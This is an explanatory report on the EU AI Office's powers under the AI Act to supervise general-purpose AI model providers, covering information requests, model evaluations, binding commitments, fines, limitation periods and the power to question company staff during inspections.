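# How the EU AI Office detects and investigates breaches by AI model providers: staff, powers, interviews and the whistleblower channel

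## What the AI Office enforces, and against whom

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, that supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It operates under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act regulates AI models and the products built on them, and divides enforcement between the Commission and the 27 member states. The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models, as Marcelin (2026) explained in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine the providers of those models.

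The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The Act's definition, which Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore decides whether to fine a model provider, and its leaders are politicians. In the summer of 2026, researchers and civil-society groups who wanted the Office to use its new powers early appealed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Pressure also came from the other side, when US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different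 digital law. Because the Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, it has less room than an independent regulator to keep its distance from such disputes.

### Models and systems

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is one of those products. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of Marcelin's examples, is a model. ChatGPT is a system, which combines a model with an interface, user accounts, filters and search tools. The Act calls a company the "provider" of a model or system if it develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. OpenAI is therefore the provider of both GPT-5 and ChatGPT. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on GPT-5, OpenAI remains the provider of the model, but the travel company is the provider of the assistant. The Act calls such a company a "downstream provider".

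The distinction between models and systems determines which rules apply and what investigators may do. OpenAI would be breaking a rule about systems if ChatGPT did not tell its users that they were dealing with a machine, and a rule about models if the company released a model without assessing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Investigators have an express right to question a company's staff during an inspection only under the rules for systems.

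According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is a rule of thumb from the Commission's guidelines, with exceptions in both directions, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the Act. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which excludes most fine-tuners. An American or Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU through a download, a cloud service or an app has the same duties as a French one, and must normally also appoint a representative in the EU.

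### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation up to date, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do;
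- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders who have opted out of having their work mined;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission when it uses its powers. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

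That exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, which carry the extra duties of Article 55. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* ties systemic risk to the most capable models and to harm that can spread at scale, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold or is going to. It may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk.

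Article 55 obliges these providers to test their models, including by deliberately attacking them, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI among these risks. These duties are harder to police than most of those in Article 53. An official can check quite quickly whether a training summary exists, but deciding whether a company tested its model well enough for biological risks takes technical judgement, and the official needs to see how the company did the tests.

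### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) matches the Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters to Article 53 and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have both judged the Code adequate for showing compliance.

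In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list was longer at the start, with some 26 signatories according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign any part of the Code, as Soares noted, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

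A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet all its obligations under the Act, but has to prove compliance another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work. xAI is a non-signatory for transparency and copyright. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and gives them "increased trust" because they are open about their measures.

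According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory can therefore follow the Code and still face a finding that it broke the Act. The Office has told signatories to expect less scrutiny, which probably makes sense because it cannot examine every company equally closely. But this also makes it harder to detect a signatory that quietly stops doing what it promised.

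### The dates, and the year without enforcement

| Date | What applies to general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first of those years, the duties were binding but the Office could not yet enforce them. It spent the time on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers send information and discuss their risk management with officials. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and wrote that it would continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A lack of formal cases is therefore weak evidence that the Office has found nothing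 wrong.

The Commission can act on a breach that began in that year if it is still going on. For example, a provider that released a model in October 2025 and has never adopted a copyright policy is breaking the law today.

It is harder to say whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that had ended by 2 August 2026. For example, a provider might have had a serious incident in February 2026 and reported it two months late. The duty to report already applied, but the fines did not. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) pointed out that the legislators had postponed penalties for model providers to August 2026, in line with the enforcement powers. The provider would probably invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which nobody may receive a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time of the offence. The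 Commission could reply that the fine had been in the legislation since 2024 and that everyone knew when it would start to apply. No court has settled the point, but the provider seems to have the better argument.

Limitation periods set how long the European Commission may wait before it acts, but they do not create a power to punish conduct from before the penalties applied. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Procedural Regulation for cases against model providers, introduces time limits for fines. For AI systems, the European Parliament and Council set the limit at five years, which in a continuing breach runs from the day the breach stops.

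Signatories have a further defence, because the European Commission promised that during the first year it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Fining one of them later for the same shortfall would be awkward. But records from that year can still serve as evidence. A provider's technical documentation must cover how it trained and tested the model, so documents from autumn 2025 can show whether the risk assessment behind a model still on sale today was sound.

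Until 2 August 2027, the Office cannot enforce these duties against providers for models that were on the market before August 2025. The law firm WSGR advises providers to establish which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning. An investigator will also need to establish whether the rules cover a model before doing anything else.

### What the AI Omnibus added

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. It extended the Office's work well beyond models. The new Article 75(1) of the AI Act gives the Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and those that form part of a very large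 online platform or search engine. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, reserves the formal status of "very large" for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| What | Example | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | GPT-5 | AI Office |
| System from the same company or group as its model | ChatGPT | AI Office, with exceptions |
| System inside a very large platform or search engine | Grok inside the social network X | AI Office |
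| Other system built on another company's model | A travel company's booking assistant | National authority |
| System that an EU institution uses | A drafting tool in an EU agency | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The original Act gave the Office some supervision of systems whose provider also made the model. The Omnibus extended this to providers in the same corporate group as the model's developer, so that a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. The European Parliament and Council cited coherence, effectiveness and the reach of these systems as reasons. The arrangement is also practical, because when a chatbot goes wrong, the cause may lie in the model or in what the company built around it, and a single authority can examine both.

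The exceptions apply only to the same-company rule. National authorities remain responsible for supervising systems related to products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The Office's competence depends on who provides the system, so a hospital or bank that merely uses ChatGPT is accountable to its national authority for that use.

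For now, the Office has fairly few rules to enforce against these systems. It can enforce the Act's outright bans, such as the one on systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and the duties to disclose and label AI. Two further bans, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

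National enforcement started late. Member states had to designate their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. A breach by a downstream company may therefore face weaker enforcement than the same breach by OpenAI.

### Where the evidence lies

The training summary is the only document that model providers must make public under their duties. Outsiders can probe a released model, but its answers, whether dangerous or harmless, do not prove whether the developer carried out a risk assessment. The company holds the test results, incident logs and details of security arrangements that would settle the matter, and often only its staff know the reasons behind them. To find a breach, the Office depends on the information it can demand from the provider, its own tests, interviews, and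 what insiders and downstream companies choose to tell it.

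## Powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines

Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and answers from model providers (Article 91), test their models (Article 92), tell them to change or withdraw a model (Article 93) and fine them (Article 101). It has to ask for information before it tests a model for compliance, but it can fine a provider whose model it has never tested. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, calls the fining power "free-standing". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers to demand, test and order changes as steps that escalate, though the law is less strict about their order.

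The detailed rules are in the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). That was eight days after the enforcement powers took effect. The Commission opens formal "proceedings" when it is considering a fine, but its officials can demand documents and test models before then. A provider may therefore spend months answering questions without facing formal proceedings. The regulation covers only models. The Commission has drafted separate rules for AI systems, which the Future of Life Institute discusses in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

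### Information requests

The Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, or for additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, does not require officials to suspect a breach, so they can routinely send every provider the same questions. Christoph saw an advantage in doing this with all signatories of the Code of Practice, because it would expose gaps before they became accepted practice. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

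According to the European Commission, the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training and test data, computing power and energy consumption. "Additional information" is much broader and could include raw test results, incident logs or the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved a release, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs them.

The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work. A national authority can do the same, for example when it is investigating a hiring tool and cannot find out enough about the underlying model. Downstream providers can lodge complaints. The Future of Life Institute considers them well placed because they receive some of the model provider's documentation and know the model better than most outsiders. It also suggests that any person could complain to a national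 authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but says this reading of the Act is unconfirmed.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act sets no minimum deadline. A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. The provider must reply electronically, with a secure signature. If officials cannot open a file or verify its signature, the file counts as not received. They must then tell the provider and let it correct the problem.

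The European Commission's rules also provide for companies to share information in real time through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data. The Commission decides how the sharing works and how long it lasts. It could presumably use this access to follow incident data on a live model instead of waiting for a report.

The people who legally represent the company must supply the answer. Lawyers may supply it on their behalf, but the company remains responsible if it is wrong. The Office therefore receives the company's official version, which may have passed through several rounds of legal review. An engineer who knows that it leaves something out has no formal role in preparing it.

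A provider that refuses to answer, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An incomplete answer is much harder to detect than a refusal, because officials need something to compare the answer with.

Documents also show only what somebody wrote down. If a team discussed a worrying test result in a meeting and nobody took notes, officials cannot obtain a record of the discussion. And because a request has to specify what information is required, officials may never ask for a report they don't know exists.

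### Structured dialogue

The Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, asking for access to a model or ordering a measure. Ahead of an evaluation, the talks can cover the company's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks and its other procedures for reducing those risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the limitation period for a fine, and the Commission can make a company's promises in the dialogue legally binding. The informal technical compliance dialogues that the Office has held since 2025 are separate, and the Act has no specific rules for them.

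The consequences for a company that declines the invitation are less clear. Article 101 does not list a refusal to talk among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could rely on the general duty to cooperate in Article 53(3). The Future of Life Institute considers it "highly plausible" that the Commission can fine breaches of that duty, because the first ground in Article 101 covers any infringement of "the relevant provisions" of the Act.

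It is similarly unclear whether a company can be fined for misleading officials during the talks. The fine for misleading information is in the same clause as the fine for ignoring a request under Article 91, so the company could argue that the clause covers only answers to formal requests. Officials can avoid the problem by repeating the important questions in a formal written request.

Through structured dialogue, officials can learn reasons that documents often omit, such as why a company chose one safety threshold over another. But the company decides whom to send, so officials are likely to meet policy staff and lawyers, plus the researchers it trusts to explain its position.

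### Model evaluations

The Office can test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, without first asking for documents. It is most likely to do so after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel. The Future of Life Institute explains that at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, and that the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Office must consult the AI Board before testing any model, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

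#### Access to the model

The Act itself mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission spelled this out in the Procedural Regulation. It can demand:

- access through an API, which is how most business customers use a model;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers;
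- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

These forms of access let an evaluator test different things. Through an ordinary API, the evaluator uses the model much as a customer does, with the company's filters in place. With the weights, the evaluator can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and so measure what someone who stole it could do. Access to the hosting infrastructure helps the evaluator check whether the company meets its duty to protect a systemic-risk model against theft, which can't be tested by prompting the model.

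The Commission must set out the technical means, the conditions and the deadline in a formal decision. It may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (the number of requests the model can handle in a given time). These standards matter because evaluators often need to run thousands of tests, and a company could obstruct them by providing only a very slow connection. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

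The access to everything that employees can use drew criticism as soon as the Commission published its draft in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called it "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and wanted the Commission to ask only for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The criticism has some merit, since companies differ in how much access they give their staff, and two providers could face different demands for the same test.

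The Commission kept the clause, but the final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to what the association wanted. The Commission may also demand more access than the company's own employees have, so a company cannot reduce its obligations by denying its own researchers access to the weights.

AI & Partners also objected that a provider cannot contest the terms of access before it must comply. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but a lawsuit does not automatically suspend it. Unless a judge agrees to suspend the decision, the provider must give access while the case continues.

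#### Switching off the logs

The European Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could track its access during an evaluation, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. AI companies normally log how people use their models, so the provider would otherwise be able to see which questions the evaluators asked and which answers worried them. It could then work out which risk the Commission was investigating and correct those particular answers without fixing the wider problem. The March draft went further, allowing the Commission to make providers "disable and remove" such logging.

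Without logs, the provider has no record of its own to check the results against, and it may later dispute a finding it cannot reproduce. Logs are also a security measure, especially when outsiders have access to a model's weights. The Commission will need to keep good records itself to defend its findings and to show who had access to what.

#### The independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally finds them through an open call with published selection criteria, and can use the call to build a standing list of experts it can appoint later without a new selection. It may appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also buy expertise under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

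When it assesses a candidate's independence, the Commission must consider:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

A contract in that period does not automatically exclude anyone. The European Commission must take it "into account", which leaves room for judgement that the Commission probably needs. Many of the people who know how to test an advanced model learned by working for the companies that build them, and Christoph described the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin. A strict ban would leave the Commission with fewer experts to choose from, but a lenient approach would make it easy for providers to attack the results.

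Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep what they learn confidential. Before appointing them, the Commission checks whether they have adequate information security, which is important for anyone who will handle the weights of a leading model. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria. The Commission can also end an appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if their security measures lapse.

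#### What a test can establish

A provider that fails to give access to its model faces the same maximum fine as one that refuses to answer questions. If it gives access, the Office can test how the model behaves now, but this may be a poor guide to its past behaviour because companies update their models often. Testing also cannot show what the company's own researchers found months earlier, or what they told their managers.

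A bad test result does not by itself prove a breach, because the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks but not to remove every risk. If evaluators find that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the Office still has to establish whether the company looked for this danger and what it did about it. Employee-level access covers the model but not employees' mailboxes, and Articles 91 to 93 contain no express power to question staff.

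### Measures and binding commitments

If the Commission wants a provider to change something, it can "request" measures where this is necessary and appropriate. The word is gentler than the power, because a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which covers the appointment of an EU representative;
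- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. If a company has never run adversarial tests on such a model, the Commission can fine it, because Article 55 is surely among the "relevant provisions" in Article 101. But it is doubtful whether the Commission can simply order the company to run the tests.

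The Commission would have to do its own evaluation of the model and find a serious concern before it could order mitigation measures. That takes longer, and the result depends on whether the model is dangerous, not on whether the company did its work. The Commission could instead restrict the model's availability until the company had run the tests, since Article 93 does not require an evaluation before market restrictions. The company would no doubt argue that this was disproportionate.

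Withdrawal and recall work best for models that a company hosts on its own servers, because it can switch off access. If a company has published a model's weights, it can take down its own download page, but copies will remain on other people's computers, so a withdrawal or recall order may achieve little.

A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding by decision and declare no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. Christoph thought the mechanism could produce results without years of litigation, but warned that accepting vague assurances would show providers how reluctant the Office was to confront them.

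Commitments are attractive to a small regulator, but once the Commission accepts them, it has little reason to establish what the provider did wrong or who knew about it. It can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the provider had supplied incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

It is less certain that the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a company offers its commitments without a formal request. The Commission might have to reopen the case and prove the underlying breach.

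### Interim measures

A dangerous model could do harm while evaluations and dialogues are under way. Under the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which may include keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation.

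The power to order interim measures is potentially the Commission's fastest, since it requires neither an earlier information request nor an evaluation. It may also be the easiest to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures. The Commission created them in an implementing regulation, which the Act authorised it to use to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and the procedure and safeguards in fine cases. A provider could argue that a power to block a product goes beyond "detailed arrangements". The Commission might answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only sets rules for using that power urgently.

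Fining a provider for ignoring an interim order raises the same difficulty. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with measures under Article 93 and for infringing the AI Act itself, but it doesn't list ignoring an interim order as a separate ground. The Commission would be in a stronger legal position if it also based an urgent order on Article 93.

### Fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

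- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with an information request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine in all four cases is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gave a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse information or access, but that figure does not appear in Article 101. It probably comes from Article 99(5), which, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, sets those amounts for giving misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

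Under Article 101, a company risks as large a fine for refusing to hand over evidence as for the breach itself. If the ceiling for refusal were lower, a company hiding a serious breach could save money by withholding the evidence and paying the smaller fine. Some companies may still risk giving an incomplete answer, since the Office might never notice what is missing.

The two halves of the ceiling affect large and small providers very differently, as three invented companies illustrate:

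| Provider | Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |
| Medium | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Small | €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million |

The large company is roughly the size of Google's parent, Alphabet, for which Christoph put the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. The small company could in theory be fined three quarters of a year's revenue. Article 99, which sets the fines for most other breaches of the Act, caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two amounts, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. That would be €600,000 here. Article 101 sets no lower cap for small firms, but the Commission must keep every fine proportionate, so it is very unlikely to fine a start-up €15 million.

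The fine that a provider in a larger group could face depends heavily on whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers only to the providers' own "annual total worldwide turnover". In *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the law firm Freshfields reads this as the turnover of the whole group. If the courts disagreed, a group could lower its exposure to fines by placing its models with a subsidiary that has little revenue.

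Even on the broad reading, the maximum fine is not high by EU standards. Christoph compared it with 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. For practices that the AI Act bans, the maximum is 7% or €35 million, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* confirms. However, the Commission fines model providers directly, while national authorities enforce the privacy law, and critics consider some of them slow and understaffed.

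The Commission also seems to lack the power to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day a company refuses to comply. It has this power under the Digital Services Act. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such payments in its rules on calculating the amount, and the Procedural Regulation mentions them in its time limits, but neither text gives the Commission the power to impose them. A company that refuses to hand over a document therefore faces a single fine, though the Commission could presumably send a new request and fine it again.

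When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission must also prove intent or negligence. This should be easy when a provider has published no training summary, because that can hardly happen by accident. It is harder when a provider assessed a risk and got it wrong. The case may then depend on whether anyone had warned the managers, which technical documentation and model tests are unlikely to show.

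### The right to reply and the time limits

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, a written statement of its case. The provider gains access to the Commission's file only after receiving these findings, and has at least 21 days to reply to them. The March draft set a minimum of 14 days, which CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) flagged as a point for providers to watch.

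The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, excluding annexes of supporting evidence. The European Commission may extend the deadline on request, but can ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is a short time to dispute how to test a model for biological risks, especially if the company has no logs of the Commission's tests. Large companies will manage, and will probably ask for more time anyway, but a small provider without specialist lawyers could struggle.

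If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it adopts a decision closing the proceedings. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must let that provider give its views before closing it.

The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start on the day it stops. Any action the Commission takes for its investigation restarts the period, and the regulation lists information requests, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, even if the Commission sends further requests. Time during which a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice does not count.

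If a provider's breach ends in March 2027 and the Commission does nothing, it can no longer impose a fine after March 2032. If it sends an information request about the breach in February 2031, a new five-year period runs until February 2036. A request for access to the model in 2035 would restart the period again, but the ten-year limit means the Commission could not impose a fine after March 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

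Informal technical compliance dialogues are not on the list of actions that restart the five-year limitation period. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that such talks were part of an investigation, but a provider would reply that they were only supervision. For a breach that ended years ago, the Office would be wise to send a formal request before the period expires, even if the provider is still cooperating.

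## The right to question company staff

Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, which the AI Omnibus added in July 2026, lets AI Office officials question a company's employees and record the answers when they inspect the company over one of its AI systems. Officials can then hear about a safety test from the engineer who ran it, before lawyers have edited the account. They do not have this power when they investigate a general-purpose model.

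### How an inspection works

The power builds on an older product safety law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) allows national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, to make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. The Omnibus (final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database) gives the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises and sets conditions for using those powers.

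Before an inspection, the Office must inform the market surveillance authority in the member state where the company or its legal representative is based, but it doesn't have to warn the company. During the inspection, it must tell the company what it is investigating and why, what the fines are for giving false information, and that the company can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice. The Office can use its inspection powers before it opens a formal investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

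The officials may then:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU;
- examine books, data and other material, whatever the medium;
- take copies or extracts;
- ask the company, its representatives or its staff for oral or written explanations, and record the answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The explanations must concern "factors or documents" related to the subject and purpose of the inspection. "Factors" is probably a drafting error, since the word in the equivalent clauses of competition law and the Digital Services Act is "facts".

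These powers are most useful together. An official who has just copied an internal test report can ask its author what a figure means, and ask a colleague the same question. Inspections can also be remote. The Act doesn't explain how these work, but officials could presumably examine files over a secure connection and question staff by video.

In some member states, the Office must get a judge's authorisation before its officials can enter business premises. It may also apply as a precaution when it isn't sure whether authorisation is required. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the Office suspects an infringement and how serious it is. But the judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision was lawful.

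If anyone obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the Office and can call in the police. The Office can ask a national authority to carry out the whole inspection on its behalf. National officials then act under their own law, so their right to question staff may be wider or narrower than the Office's.

### Penalties for silence and false answers

The police can get officials into a building, but they can't make an engineer answer questions. The Office depends on financial penalties to get answers, and these fall on the company, not the employee.

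Under Article 75c, a company that doesn't comply with an inspection decision risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million. A large company therefore faces a lower maximum fine for a false answer than for a refusal. The lower fine appears to cover spoken answers given during an inspection, because the Act requires the Office to mention that fine when it conducts one. A company might still argue, though weakly, that the fine covers only replies to "a request" and that an inspector's spoken question isn't one.

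The Office can also impose periodic penalty payments until the company provides "correct or complete answers or explanations". The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, so a company with an annual turnover of €300 billion would pay up to about €41 million a day, and one with €20 million up to about €2,700. The clumsy wording could also be read as 5% of annual turnover for each day, but the legislators can hardly have meant that, because it would bankrupt most companies within weeks.

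Daily penalties for withholding answers apply only in an inspection that the Office has ordered by formal decision. They should work well against a company that tells its staff to say nothing, but less well against an engineer who claims not to remember, because the Office must first show that the answer is incomplete. Copied emails and a second witness can help it show this.

### Why the power does not extend to models

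Article 75a(4) applies to the Office's tasks under Section 3 of the Act's chapter on enforcement, which covers the two groups of AI systems in Article 75(1). The rules for investigating model providers are in Section 5, which the European Parliament and Council did not change when they adopted the Omnibus. The Omnibus amends no articles between 77 and 95 or between 99 and 111, so the articles on information requests, evaluations, measures and fines for models stayed the same.

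The Procedural Regulation doesn't give the European Commission a right to question a provider's employees either, though the Commission can demand the same access to a model as those employees have. Interviews are also missing from the regulation's list of steps that restart the limitation period, but that list isn't exhaustive, so the omission alone proves little.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* also doesn't list interviews among the powers over models. Neither does the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and Christoph discussed no power to interview anyone. The word "inspect" in the headline of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, suggests a broader power, but the article's summary describes a power to evaluate models, which involves testing them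 without visiting the company.

The best argument for a wider power relies on the Act's general wording. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the Office should be able to take "all necessary actions" to monitor model providers. Article 89 of the Act has similar wording, and Article 53(3) obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission. The Office could argue that interviewing the head of safety testing is a necessary action, and that a provider that refuses to make that person available isn't cooperating.

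This is enough for the Office to ask for an interview, but probably not to compel one. The duty to cooperate applies when the Commission exercises its powers, so the Commission first needs a power to question staff. The legislators put such a power in Article 75a and attached safeguards to it. A court would be reluctant to read the same power, without the safeguards, into a general phrase about monitoring.

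### Learning about a model through its chatbot

Many large developers run a chatbot on their own model, and the same engineer may work on both. Officials who inspect the company over its chatbot could therefore learn a good deal about the model.

Article 75a(8) permits the AI Office to use the information it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". That covers the whole AI Act, including the rules for models, so on a plain reading the office can use an answer about a chatbot in a case about its model. Recital 32, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, supports this reading. It allows authorities to use information from an investigation under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act to enforce the other law only if the company agrees. The AI Act sets no such condition for using information across its own rules for systems and models.

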